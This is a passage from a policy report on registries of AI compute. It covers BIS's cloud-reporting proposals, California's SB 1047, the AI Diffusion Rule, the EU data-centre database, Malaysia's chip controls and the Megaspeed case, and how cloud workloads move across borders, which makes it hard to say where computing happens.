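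Most commenters also expected substantial costs. They told BIS that providers had no standard set of customer data and normally required only an email address and a means of payment. The summary does not attribute these views to particular companies, but several of the requests would clearly have helped cloud firms. Commenters asked BIS to let providers adapt their checks to the risk, to exempt providers that already followed good security practices, and to leave out the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. BIS agreed to all three. Excluding subsidiaries made the proposal much less useful for learning about compute abroad, because a provider could presumably run a data centre in Singapore through a local subsidiary that owned the chips and had no duty to check customers.

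Some commenters warned that letting the Commerce Secretary restrict accounts from particular places or people would lead foreign customers to move to providers in other countries. Identity checks, a separate part of the plan, could have the same effect on a smaller scale.

BIS was very unsure how many companies the January proposal would affect. It counted about 25 American providers directly. Its upper limit of 1,837 also included every telecommunications reseller in the census, although most of them do not sell cloud services. Its cost estimates ranged from about $271,000 to $171.7 million a year. BIS could not estimate the number of foreign resellers because only the providers had that information, which the rule would have let BIS obtain.

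In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to the September proposal's use of computing thresholds to decide who must report. A fixed threshold becomes a poorer guide to what a model can do as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, a model as capable as one that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take 3.3 × 10^25 a year later and would fall outside the rule.

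BIS could have answered the objection by updating the number, as the executive order required. The objection is also stronger against the reports on models than against those on clusters. A threshold of 10^26 operations is a proxy for dangerous abilities, which BIS could not measure directly, whereas a cluster's speed is one of the facts a registry is supposed to record.

BIS justified the September proposal mainly by the need for safe, reliable and secure AI in national defence. It argued that military suppliers were already using AI in vehicles, sensors and cybersecurity software, so the government had to know which companies could develop advanced models and how well they protected those models. This is a better argument for counting the companies with enough hardware than for mapping every large cluster. BIS did not explain why national defence required knowing where the clusters were.

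### California's bill and the AI Diffusion Rule

In August 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which included a state version of the customer checks. The bill mainly set safety duties for model developers, but it also covered anyone operating a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. Its definition of a cluster, unlike the one in Executive Order 14110, did not require the machines to be in a single data centre.

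The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Whenever a customer used enough compute to train one, the operator would have to identify the customer, record its business purpose and assess whether it intended to train such a model. The operator would repeat the assessment each time the customer used that much compute, keep the records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request. It would also have to be able to shut down the customer's machines promptly.

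The bill treated American and foreign customers alike, so it would have filled one of the gaps in the January proposal. Operators would have kept the records until the attorney general asked for them, so the bill would not have created a registry. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In an argument similar to Omaar's objection, he said that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be equally dangerous. Senate Bill 53, the AI safety law he signed a year later, did not include the duties for cluster operators.

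BIS tried a different approach with the AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The rule would have required licences to export advanced AI chips to most of the world, with exceptions for the United States' closest allies. For many other countries, it would have limited ordinary licensed sales to about 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s would not have needed a licence or counted towards the limit.

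Large operators could avoid the country limits by obtaining one of two data-centre authorisations. A company based in the United States or one of 18 allied countries could apply for "universal" status, which would let it build data centres in most countries without a licence for each shipment. It would have to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI compute in the United States and the allied countries, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. American companies would also have to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States. A company based elsewhere, such as Birch in Singapore, could seek "national" status for one country at a time, with a compute limit that rose each quarter.

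BIS would have needed unusually complete information to enforce these percentages. An American company with 1 million H100-equivalents, for example, could have placed up to 70,000 in Malaysia. To check compliance with that limit, BIS would have had to know the company's total stock and its Malaysian stock, and to learn of any significant change in either. The rule would in effect have given BIS a register of every approved company's chips by country. The register would not by itself have shown who was renting the chips, and the exception for small orders would have left out many smaller owners.

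Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the Commerce Department, now under President Trump, announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The department said the rule would have burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with countries it treated as second-tier. Formal repeal came later. BIS kept its older programme for approving individual foreign data centres, including the half-yearly reports mentioned earlier, but the programme covers only operators that choose to apply.

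### What the government learned

None of these instruments produced a registry:

| Instrument | What happened to it | Information that reached the government |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13984, January 2021 | Apparently still in force in 2025, but without a final rule to carry it out | No customer records |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 | Answers to one confidential survey |
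| Customer-identification proposal, January 2024 | No final rule appears to have followed by October 2026 | Public comments only |
| Quarterly reporting proposal, September 2024 | No final rule appears to have followed | Public comments only |
| California's Senate Bill 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | None |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | The Commerce Department declined to enforce it from May 2025 | No reports under its data-centre authorisations, as far as is known |

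The customer-identification proposal has the most complicated legal position because it drew on two executive orders. Executive Order 14110, which contained the instructions on foreign resellers and on reports of training runs, has been revoked, according to a note to the United States Code reproduced by CustomsMobile. The basic identity checks came from Executive Order 13984, which a 2025 presidential message to Congress, *Taking Additional Steps with Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (U.S. Government Publishing Office), still cited as part of the national emergency over cyberattacks. BIS could therefore probably finish the identity checks under the older order, but it would need another basis for the AI-specific parts.

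The September proposal had even less time to be finalized. Comments closed on 11 October 2024, and AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, still listed it as unfinished in mid-November. The order behind it was revoked two months later.

The survey is the one clear case in which the government used the 2023 order to obtain information from companies. BIS sent it on 26 January 2024, 88 days after President Biden signed the order. Companies that BIS had identified as developing, or planning to develop, the largest models were required to answer. When BIS proposed the quarterly system, it said it had collected information under the part of the order that covered both models and clusters. It did not say how many companies had replied or whether any had reported a cluster,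 and the Defense Production Act generally prohibits it from publishing the answers.

BIS's choice of recipients probably limited what it learned about hardware. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all develop models and own large numbers of chips, so a survey of developers could have covered much of the country's AI compute. But the survey may not have gone to companies that mainly rent chips to others, possibly including Oracle and CoreWeave, which supply much of OpenAI's compute.

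The survey answers also became outdated quickly. xAI's Memphis cluster reached 100,000 H100s six months after BIS sent the survey, so BIS could have learned of it only if xAI was among the recipients and disclosed its plans. The quarterly notices would have addressed this by requiring companies to report new clusters six months ahead.

BIS could presumably send out another survey. Revoking Executive Order 14110 removed the instruction to collect the information but apparently not the power to do so, because BIS had relied on Defense Production Act authority that the president delegated to the Commerce Department in a separate 2012 order.

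## From 2024: registries of data centres in Europe, the United States and Malaysia

The American proposals for reporting large clusters never took effect, but the European Union has run a database of data centres since 2024. Its purpose is to measure energy efficiency, so it covers ordinary data centres as well as those that house AI chips. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires reports on any data centre whose servers, storage and network equipment have a combined power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. Operators had to send their first reports by 15 September 2024 and the second by 15 May 2025, and they now report annually on the previous calendar year. In a colocation building, the building's operator reports, not the tenants. A company with data centres in several places files a separate report for each.

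The 500-kilowatt threshold is low enough to cover any single site that could train a large model. If the rest of the servers and the network add 60 per cent to the chips' own power, 500 kilowatts will support about 450 H100s. The 3,200 H100s that could reach the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations in 90 days would need about 3.6 megawatts. A developer would have to spread them across at least eight buildings to keep them all out of the database.

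| Subject | What the operator reports | Use in tracking AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, owner, operator, municipality, type of data centre, opening date | Shows who runs the building and roughly where it is |
| Electricity | Installed equipment power, total consumption, consumption of the computing equipment | Limits the number of chips that can be running |
| Servers and storage | Rated server performance, storage capacity | Poor: operators may estimate performance from the part numbers of ordinary processors |
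| Data traffic | Average bandwidth and yearly volume in each direction | Might help to tell a site that serves users from one that trains models |
| Environment | Water, waste heat, renewable energy, refrigerants, temperature | Very little |

The database has no fields for AI chips or tenants. The regulation suggests that colocation operators collect their customers' figures through an "anonymous internal reporting mechanism", in which case the report would reach governments without the customers' names.

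The Commission can read every report, and each government can read those from its own territory, but both must keep the figures for individual sites confidential. The public sees only totals and averages for each country and for the EU. The largest published size class starts at 10 megawatts, so the published figures don't distinguish a 12-megawatt hall from a 500-megawatt AI campus. An official looking for large AI clusters could at least sort the confidential entries by power and start with the biggest.

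That would work only if operators reported, and many did not. Researchers working for the Commission had estimated how many data centres to expect from each country in the first round. The Green Web Foundation, a non-profit, compared those estimates with the reports received. It says Czechia sent no data and only about one in six Irish data centres took part. The foundation knew of no consequences for failing to report. Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data* adds that many operators lacked sufficient or accurate figures. Later rounds may have gone better. But officials can't identify the missing sites from an estimate of their number. They would need another list, such as the grid companies' records of large connections.

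### The American bills and China's identifiers

In June 2026, members of the U.S. Congress introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* as H.R. 9183 in the House and S. 4727 in the Senate. It would require operators of AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report yearly to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A 2024 version would have made reporting voluntary and had no size threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

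The bill counts facilities on adjacent or "otherwise connected" sites as one data centre, so a company could not avoid reporting by splitting a campus into two halls. Its 50-megawatt threshold would also be lower than the one in Executive Order 14110. If a whole site draws twice as much power as its chips, the 101,000 H100s needed to reach the order's threshold on the strictest count would require about 141 megawatts. A site could still hold some 35,700 H100s without having to report, and at 40 per cent utilisation those would perform 10^26 operations in 81 days.

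The reports would cover electricity, water, pollution, electronic waste, noise and light, but would not have to include the number of chips or the names of customers. The EPA would also have to write guidelines for reporting "performance per watt". If the agency measured performance in FLOP/s, anyone could estimate a site's computing capacity by multiplying the figure by the site's power. However, operators might well call the figure a trade secret, and the bill exempts confidential commercial information from publication.

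The bill covers tenants only through a separate one-year study, in which the EPA would examine how ownership and leasing arrangements affect a data centre's environmental impact. An operator that ignored the reporting duty would have six months to comply before the EPA could fine it, and the bill does not specify the size of the fine. Both versions were still with committees in late November 2026. The sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress, which meets in January 2027 with a Democratic majority in the House.

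China plans to keep records of computing resources instead of buildings. MIIT's *提升我国公共算力使用效率和服务水平* (2025), an explanation of the plan by a bureau of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, describes a unified system of identifiers for publicly available computing resources with different owners and designs. The ministry wants customers to find computing power and move work between suppliers as easily as they use water or electricity. Officials could use such a catalogue to see what capacity is on offer, but the identifiers alone would not show who is using it.

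### Malaysia's permits for chips that leave

Malaysia took up the issue because of chip smuggling. In March 2025 its then trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, said that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Malay Mail's *Malaysia to boost export controls following US scrutiny* (2025). Singapore had charged three men in a $390 million fraud case over servers suspected of passing through Malaysia on their way to China. Zafrul said investigators had found no evidence that the chips had reached the Malaysian data centre named as their destination.

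The Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) responded with a control on exports, transit and transhipment. News reports give different dates for it. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* gives July 2026, while The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026), a version of the same story, gives July 2025. The second date is correct, since MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025) is dated 14 July 2025 and took effect immediately. Malaysia notified the World Trade Organization of the measure in July 2026, which may have added to the confusion.

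The directive applies to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and to some weaker ones. The H100, at about 15,800, is far above that threshold. Anyone who wants to send such chips out of Malaysia must notify the ministry 30 days ahead if they know, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that the chips are for a "restricted activity". The directive defines this as activity connected with weapons of mass destruction. Read literally, the directive would not cover an exporter who believed that a Chinese customer wanted the chips for a chatbot.

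In practice the ministry applies the rule more broadly. MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* tells exporters to submit a form for any chip that meets the technical specification, and officials then decide whether a permit is needed. The form covers the chip model, quantity, end user's name and address, intended use and route. A company that knowingly breaks the rule faces a fine of up to 20 million ringgit (about $5 million), and an individual faces up to ten years in prison.

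These are useful entries for a registry, but officials receive them only when someone declares that chips are leaving. Importing chips into Malaysia required no permit, so the government had no total from which to subtract the declared exports and could not tell whether any chips were missing.

### The disclosure plan of November 2026

On 12 November 2026 Zafrul's successor, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced that Malaysia would require data centres to disclose their electricity consumption and the number of AI chips they import. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* reports that they would also have to disclose their locations, operators and hyperscale customers. The government would monitor data centres throughout their life, not only when approving them. At the time of the announcement, it had approved 117 projects, of which 55 were operating. Johari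 acknowledged that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips legally and then shipped them abroad.

The plan depends on a Digital Infrastructure (Data Centre) Bill, which Malaysia's Digital Ministry is drafting and expects to present to Parliament in 2027 if the government approves.

Johari later narrowed the plan, saying in a written reply to the Malaysian newspaper The Star, which The Straits Times republished, that data centres would have to declare only chips subject to United States export controls. That limit is reasonable for a government whose immediate problem is the diversion of American chips, and it spares operators a good deal of paperwork. But the record would omit an unknown amount of Malaysia's AI compute, and the United States could change the record's scope by changing its control list.

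Johari also said in the reply that the ministry did not yet have details from operators about their customers in China. These details had become urgent because a new American rule required data centres supplying large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China to obtain a licence by about mid-February 2027. The ministry was asking Washington to clarify the rule and had begun gathering customer information.

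"We do not even know who is importing these chips," Johari told Parliament on 1 December, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He had asked the United States for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's AI chips so that Malaysian officials could create registry records and check whether the equipment later left the country.

Such a list would be a start, though Nvidia may not always know the final buyer. Malaysian customs officers can more easily see who receives a shipment of servers. Part of the difficulty may have been that nobody had compiled the customs data, since journalists had already used trade records to trace one company's imports.

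### Megaspeed and Speedmatrix

That company was Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore. The New York Times found from trade records that Speedmatrix received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology between June 2024 and June 2025, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit*. Megaspeed reportedly bought $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips between June 2024 and February 2026. At the $40,000 per chip that Fist and Grunewald assumed in costing their inspections, that would be as many as 120,000 chips.

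The two allegations need different evidence. One is that Megaspeed helped to divert chips to China. The other is that chips went to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia for Chinese customers to use remotely. Megaspeed denies any illicit trade in chips. In December 2025 it said that BIS, MITI and Nvidia had all carried out inspections or reviews and found no evidence of wrongdoing.

MITI gave a different account of its role. CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* reports the ministry's statement of 13 November 2026 that it "has never cleared" either company and that any visits to the data centres were routine monitoring. Three days earlier, Johari had said the ministry was not investigating Speedmatrix because it had received no evidence of a breach of Malaysian law. The ministry was now working with customs to find out whether any of the chips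 had left Malaysia and, if so, whether legally. Singapore's police were investigating whether servers declared for Malaysia had gone on to another country.

Malaysian police opened an inquiry into chip diversion through the country in April 2025, the home minister revealed in Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin*. The inquiry also involves the central bank, the tax authority, the communications regulator and customs. The minister would not say whether it had produced evidence for the allegations or whether it covered Megaspeed or Speedmatrix. None of this establishes that either company did anything illegal. But 19 months after the inquiry began, the ministry leading it still could not say whether chips that one well-known importer had brought in were in the country.

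Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to count its chips and independently confirm that it complies with export controls, according to Malaysiakini's *Dakwaan M'sia pintas sekatan cip Nvidia ke China*. A complete count, with serial numbers matched to purchases, would be strong evidence about whether chips had been diverted, but it wouldn't show whether Chinese customers were using them remotely, because rented chips stay in their racks.

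### How many chips run on 100 megawatts?

Malaysia's plan would give officials both a declared number of chips and an electricity reading, and they could check one against the other. The calculation is

number of chips = site power ÷ (power per chip × server factor × PUE)

The server factor accounts for the ordinary processors, memory, storage and network equipment that AI chips need. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the site's total energy use divided by the energy used by its computing equipment, so it accounts for cooling and electrical losses.

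The example is a site that draws 100 megawatts and contains only one type of chip, running at its rated power. Tom's Hardware gives that rating as 700 watts for the H100 and 1,000 watts for the newer B200. A plausible range for PUE is 1.15 to 1.35, the limits for the most efficient class and the third class of data centre in the European Commission's draft *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026). The server factors are assumptions.

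| Server factor and PUE | If the chips are H100s | If the chips are B200s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 and 1.15 | 88,700 | 62,100 |
| 1.6 and 1.25 | 71,400 | 50,000 |
| 1.8 and 1.35 | 58,800 | 41,200 |

The same electricity bill could correspond to anywhere from 41,200 to 88,700 chips. Guessing the wrong chip generation also skews the estimate of computing power, in the opposite direction from the chip count. If one B200 has the computing power of two H100s, the 50,000 B200s in the middle row equal 100,000 H100s, so the B200 site has fewer chips but 40 per cent more compute than the H100 site.

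Better records would narrow the range. The European database includes both total consumption and the computing equipment's consumption, so officials can calculate PUE directly. If they knew the chips were H100s and the PUE was 1.25, the range would shrink to between 63,500 and 81,600. Knowing the server model would narrow it further. Even so, a smuggler who removed 10,000 of 71,400 H100s would reduce the site's demand by only 14 megawatts, and officials might attribute that to lower use that month.

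Chips also draw less than their rated power when they are not fully used. A reading of 60 megawatts could mean that all the chips are there but partly idle, or that two-fifths of them are missing or still in boxes, since installation can take months. For these reasons Tom's Hardware concludes that reliable verification would need physical audits or a way to track individual processors. The method is better at detecting crude fraud. For example, it would raise suspicion about an operator that declared 70,000 H100s but used only 5 megawatts for a year.

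Johari's decision to exclude chips outside American controls would weaken even this check. Uncontrolled chips use electricity too, so an operator could export its controlled chips, replace them with uncontrolled ones and use about as much electricity as before. Officials would have to know about both kinds of chip to notice the swap.

Another part of the plan might deter fraud more simply. Data centres would pay for all the electrical capacity they reserve, whether they use it or not, so using an empty hall to hide fraud would be expensive. The government's main purpose, though, is to stop companies from reserving power years before they need it.

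None of these calculations identifies a user, since the chips would draw the same power whoever rented them.

### What a colocation operator can report

Officials could ask the building's operator, but a colocation operator may not know either. In the earlier example, Cedar could name its tenant, the Singaporean cloud company Birch, but nobody further down the chain. Speedmatrix, like Birch, is a tenant that puts its own chips in other companies' data centres.

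A data centre can also change tenants with no visible change to the building. Bridge Data Centres told its lenders in February 2026 that it had reassigned 68.4 megawatts at a Malaysian site from Megaspeed to another cloud provider, Zenlayer, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Business Times. The switch would not have appeared in a register of addresses and electrical capacity. Listing tenants would have revealed it, but not the customers who rent computing power from Zenlayer.

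Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research in Malaysia, said it was understandable that the ministry lacked customer data, because nobody had previously required operators to provide it and most had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. He thought the first priority should be a secure and confidential reporting system that would let the authorities identify affected facilities without exposing commercially sensitive information.

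Confidentiality agreements explain past secrecy but are a weaker reason for an exemption, because they commonly allow disclosures that the law requires. A clear statutory duty would therefore remove most of the contractual problem. The worry that competitors could learn a developer's plans is more serious, and Tan's proposal deals with it sensibly. The European database already takes a similar approach, keeping entries for individual sites confidential and publishing totals.

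But a secure channel would not protect customers from governments. Johari has said that Malaysia is prepared to tell the United States, on request, which facilities house particular chips. Encryption would not do much to reassure a customer who fears American sanctions more than commercial rivals, and that customer might choose a provider in another country. Malaysia could limit the risk by stating in the law what it will share and why, although the United States would probably press for more.

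An operator also cannot report names it never had, even in confidence. Tan spoke of identifying facilities, which Cedar could help with, and Europe's first reporting round suggests that promising confidentiality is not enough to get full answers. To learn about users, Malaysia would have to place the reporting duty on whoever controls the servers. It could do this to Birch, even though Birch is headquartered in Singapore, because the chips are in Malaysia. It could not do the same to Dogwood, Birch's reseller in Dubai, so it would have to require Birch to collect the names of Dogwood's customers as a condition of supplying Dogwood. BIS had proposed a similar rule for foreign resellers in January 2024.

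## From 2024: computing work that has no single location

A Malaysian law could require Birch to report its chips, its customers and even its resellers' clients, but the customers' work need not stay in Malaysia. Moving 1,000 AI chips abroad takes trucks, export papers and weeks of installation, whereas a customer can move a program to other chips by transferring files, leaving the original chips where the register lists them.

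### How a job moves while the chips stay put

Cloud customers seldom choose a particular machine. Many rent a virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer with its own operating system, and the provider decides which physical server runs it. Others send the provider a container, which packages a program with the software it needs so it can run on any suitable server. If the server running the container fails, the provider starts the container on another, and the customer may not notice.

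Providers leave the choice of where a job runs to a scheduler, a program that assigns waiting jobs to free machines. It can select sites as well as servers, based on price, spare capacity and any limits the customer has set on where its data may go. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a network between the company's AI data centres that allows "dynamic allocation of diverse AI workloads", so that fewer chips sit idle.

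A training job can move between clusters because developers save it regularly. The saved copy, or checkpoint, contains the model's parameters, the running averages that the training method keeps for each parameter, and the position in the training data. A common method needs about 12 bytes per parameter, so a checkpoint of Llama 3.1 405B would be about 4.9 terabytes. Sending it to another country over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 65 minutes. If the new cluster belongs to a different provider, that provider sees a job begin but has no record of the operations already done.

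Customers who save their work can also rent "spot" capacity, which providers sell cheaply but can take back, often with two minutes' warning or less. Short rentals suit customers with little money. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* mentions start-ups in Kenya that work at night because overseas capacity costs less then.

Resale can change the user without any technical step, as when Dogwood replaces one client with another. When a company offers a finished model through an online interface, the user may change with every request. The company can also answer one question from Texas and the next from Ireland, and hardly anyone will notice the difference in travel time. Light covers a kilometre of optical fibre in about 5 microseconds, so the round trip to a data centre 10,000 kilometres away adds only a tenth of a second.

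None of this would make a register of chips and owners wrong. The damage is to entries that connect the chips with people or work:

| Arrangement | What can change | Effect on a registry |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine or container | The server | A record of which chips a customer is using becomes stale |
| Scheduling across regions | The site, and perhaps the legal territory | The address of the customer's work becomes stale |
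| Saving and resuming | The site, the operator and the territory | The provider's name becomes stale, and the new provider counts from zero |
| Short-term rental | The customer | A quarterly customer list omits most of the quarter's users |
| Resale | The end user | No entry changes, because the provider's customer is still the reseller |
| Access to a finished model | The user | No entry exists, because the user never rents a chip |

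The largest jobs are much harder to move. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) points out that operators cannot move compute freely without regard to power, cooling, delay and reliability. Few sites have 16,000 matching chips free at once. The training data must also be moved. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which at 4 bytes each come to 62 terabytes and would take 14 hours to transfer over the same connection, although training could resume before all the data arrived. A monthly report would therefore probably give the right location for a run that fills a large cluster for three months, but it would often be wrong about jobs that need a few hundred chips for a few days.

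### One job in one week

Suppose Elm, the Brazilian developer, has a subsidiary in Portugal that rents 1,000 H100s directly from Birch for a week. Elm wants to adapt a 70-billion-parameter model for its client, the insurance company. Birch has a cluster in Japan as well as its chips in Malaysia.

On Monday the job starts in Cedar's building in Malaysia, and engineers at Elm's head office in São Paulo monitor it remotely. At midday on Thursday another customer's reservation of the Malaysian chips begins, so Birch's scheduler saves the job and sends the checkpoint to Japan. The 840-gigabyte file takes 11 minutes to transfer at 10 gigabits per second. The job resumes within the hour and finishes on Sunday night. The Portuguese subsidiary pays the invoice, the parent company downloads the model to Brazil, and Birch deletes the working files. By Monday morning a different customer is using the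 Japanese chips.

No chip crossed a border or changed owners that week, so a chip register in Malaysia or Japan would have no new entries. Electricity readings in both countries would hardly differ from the week before. The Portuguese tax authority might find a bill for computing services. Brazil would have no record, though Brazilians directed the job and received the model. Only Birch, in a fifth country, could link the two halves of the job, but its customer file lists the Portuguese subsidiary.

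At 40 per cent utilisation, the whole job took about 2.4 × 10^23 operations, half in each country. If Malaysia and Japan each required a report on any job that performed 2 × 10^23 operations on its territory, neither would receive one. If each instead asked for the job's worldwide total, both would receive a report, and anyone who added the two totals would count the job twice. To prevent that, both reports would need to use the same identifier for the job, and Birch would have to keep that identifier when the job moved.

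### What a law could treat as the location

Each country in the example has some claim to be the place where the computing happened. A legislator could choose from at least seven definitions:

| Place the law could choose | In the example | What the choice misses |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Malaysia, then Japan | The half of the job done elsewhere, and the people who directed it |
| Where the provider has its headquarters | Singapore | Foreign providers with chips in the same building |
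| Where the customer on the contract is registered | Portugal | The parent company, and any clients of a reseller |
| Where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters | Brazil | Clients for whom the customer works, and front companies with no formal parent |
| Where the people giving the commands are | Brazil | Staff who connect through a server in another country |
| Where the customer keeps the model and data | Malaysia, Japan, then Brazil | Other copies, and the computing that produced the model |
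| Where the finished model affects people | Brazil, and anywhere else the client sells insurance | The training itself, until someone uses the model |

Existing and proposed rules link computing to a country in different ways. Malaysia's planned disclosure law uses the location of the building. The American customer-identification draft of 2024 used the provider's nationality, while the export rule of October 2023 used the headquarters of the buyer's ultimate parent. The European Union's AI Act applies to models placed on the European market, wherever they were trained. These choices suit the rules' different purposes, but two governments that both claim to record "AI compute in Brazil" could be counting different things.

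International law allows more than one state to claim authority over the same conduct. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) explains that a state may claim authority over conduct that takes place on its territory or has substantial effects there (the territorial principle), and over its citizens and companies when they act abroad (the nationality principle). Both the United States and China have laws that compel their companies to hand over data to the government, wherever the companies store it.

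Singapore could therefore order Birch to produce its logs for the whole week, Malaysia could demand the logs from the Malaysian half, and Brazil could question Elm. A government with a valid claim may still not get what it asks for. Richardson and colleagues stress that actual control depends on a government's power to enforce its orders, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. One government might also demand information that another government's privacy law forbids Birch to provide.

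Heim and colleagues designed their scheme around legal entities instead of buildings. The example supports that choice, since only Birch's records follow the job from Malaysia to Japan. The drawback is that a government then depends on the nationality of the providers. Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how far American authority would reach on this basis. They searched public sources on 193 countries and listed 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States, in 123 countries, with announced investments of $360 billion.

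American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects but 48 per cent by value. Chinese companies operated 8 per cent of the projects and 5 per cent by value, which Richardson and colleagues think is probably an underestimate. They could not identify an operator for 36 per cent of the total value, so American companies operated three-quarters of the value that could be attributed. The United States would thus have legal authority over a great deal of computing that it could not inspect on its own soil.

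The figures are rough because they use investment as a proxy for computing capacity, include projects that may never be built, and stop at the third quarter of 2024. The definition of an operator, which includes any firm that runs a data centre or provides cloud services, matters more here. Cedar and Birch would both qualify, but an order would produce electricity bills from Cedar and customer files from Birch.

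### Territory, provider and chip maker

Governments that want "compute sovereignty", meaning control over the computing their AI depends on, face the same choice of definitions. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu's *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025) distinguishes between the amount of AI compute on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips.

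The study covers nine public cloud providers with about 70 per cent of the global market: Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the United States; Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China; and Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud from Europe. The researchers found 225 cloud regions, which ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* defines as clusters of large, interconnected data centres. Of these, 132 had AI chips. They were in 32 countries according to The Decoder, or 33 according to ITPro. Twenty-four of the 33 had chips suitable for training, and the other nine had only chips suited to running finished models.

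Counting by territory gives a very different picture from counting by provider:

| | AI-equipped regions on its territory | AI-equipped regions run by its companies |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 87 |
| China | 22 | 39 |
| European Union (for companies, all of Europe) | 27 | 6 |
| Rest of the world | 57 | None in the sample |

American companies must therefore run at least 61 regions outside the United States. At least 21 of the 27 regions in the European Union belong to American or Chinese companies. A European register of sites would thus list more AI regions than an American one, but foreign firms would hold most of the customer files. Nvidia supplies most of the chips, regardless of who runs the region. If sovereignty requires domestic territory and domestic providers, only the United States, China and a few European countries qualify in this sample. Requiring domestic chips as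 well would presumably exclude the European countries.

The sample favours this result somewhat because it leaves out smaller local providers. It also leaves out private clusters and government supercomputers. According to OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, which describes the method, the census shows which types of chip are available in each region but not how many, so a region with 200 chips counts as much as one with 200,000. The researchers took their data from providers' websites and customer menus, so the census shows where customers can rent chips but not who rents them.

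Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu conclude that the most relevant level depends on what a government wants to achieve. Territory matters most for electricity planning or the power to send inspectors. The provider's nationality would be more useful for finding users, because the provider holds their accounts. The origin of the chips matters for export controls but gives no information about any particular customer.

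### One training run in several data centres

Elm's job used two sites one after the other, but large developers have also begun to use several sites at once for a single training run. The simplest method is data parallelism, in which every site has a copy of the model and processes a share of each batch of training data. Each site calculates how its share would change the parameters. The sites then exchange these results, average them and apply the same update, so all the copies stay identical. If the exchange is slow, hundreds of thousands of chips may sit idle until it finishes.

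Google used this method to train Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* Nvidia tested it over a longer distance in May 2025, training a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

Microsoft is building a permanent system of this kind. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* reports that in October 2025 the company opened a data centre in Atlanta with a dedicated fibre connection to another in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometres) and five states away. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes "a network of sites supporting that one job" and names OpenAI among the users. Microsoft says it had to spread the work because of the land and power available at each place, and it plans to connect more sites. Its announcements are promotional and do not give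 the speed of the connection or name a model trained across the two sites, but they are clear that the network is meant to run a single job across several sites.

Epoch AI has examined whether developers could go much further, using the example of a training run that needs 10 gigawatts, more than any single American site can easily obtain. In its plan, 4,800 kilometres of fibre connect 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. Together, the sites would hold about 3.7 million chips and could perform 5 × 10^28 operations in about 100 days.

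The network has to be fast enough to keep these chips busy. Each step of training takes about 5 seconds of calculation, and Epoch AI wants the exchange between sites to add no more than 5 per cent, or 250 milliseconds. The time for one exchange is roughly

t = D × 5 microseconds + S / B

where D is the length of the network in kilometres, S the size of the model in bits and B the speed of the connection in bits per second. The distance contributes 24 milliseconds. Epoch AI assumes a model with 72 trillion parameters, which at 16 bits each comes to 1.15 × 10^15 bits. At 6 petabits (6 × 10^15 bits) per second, sending it takes 192 milliseconds, for a total of about 216.

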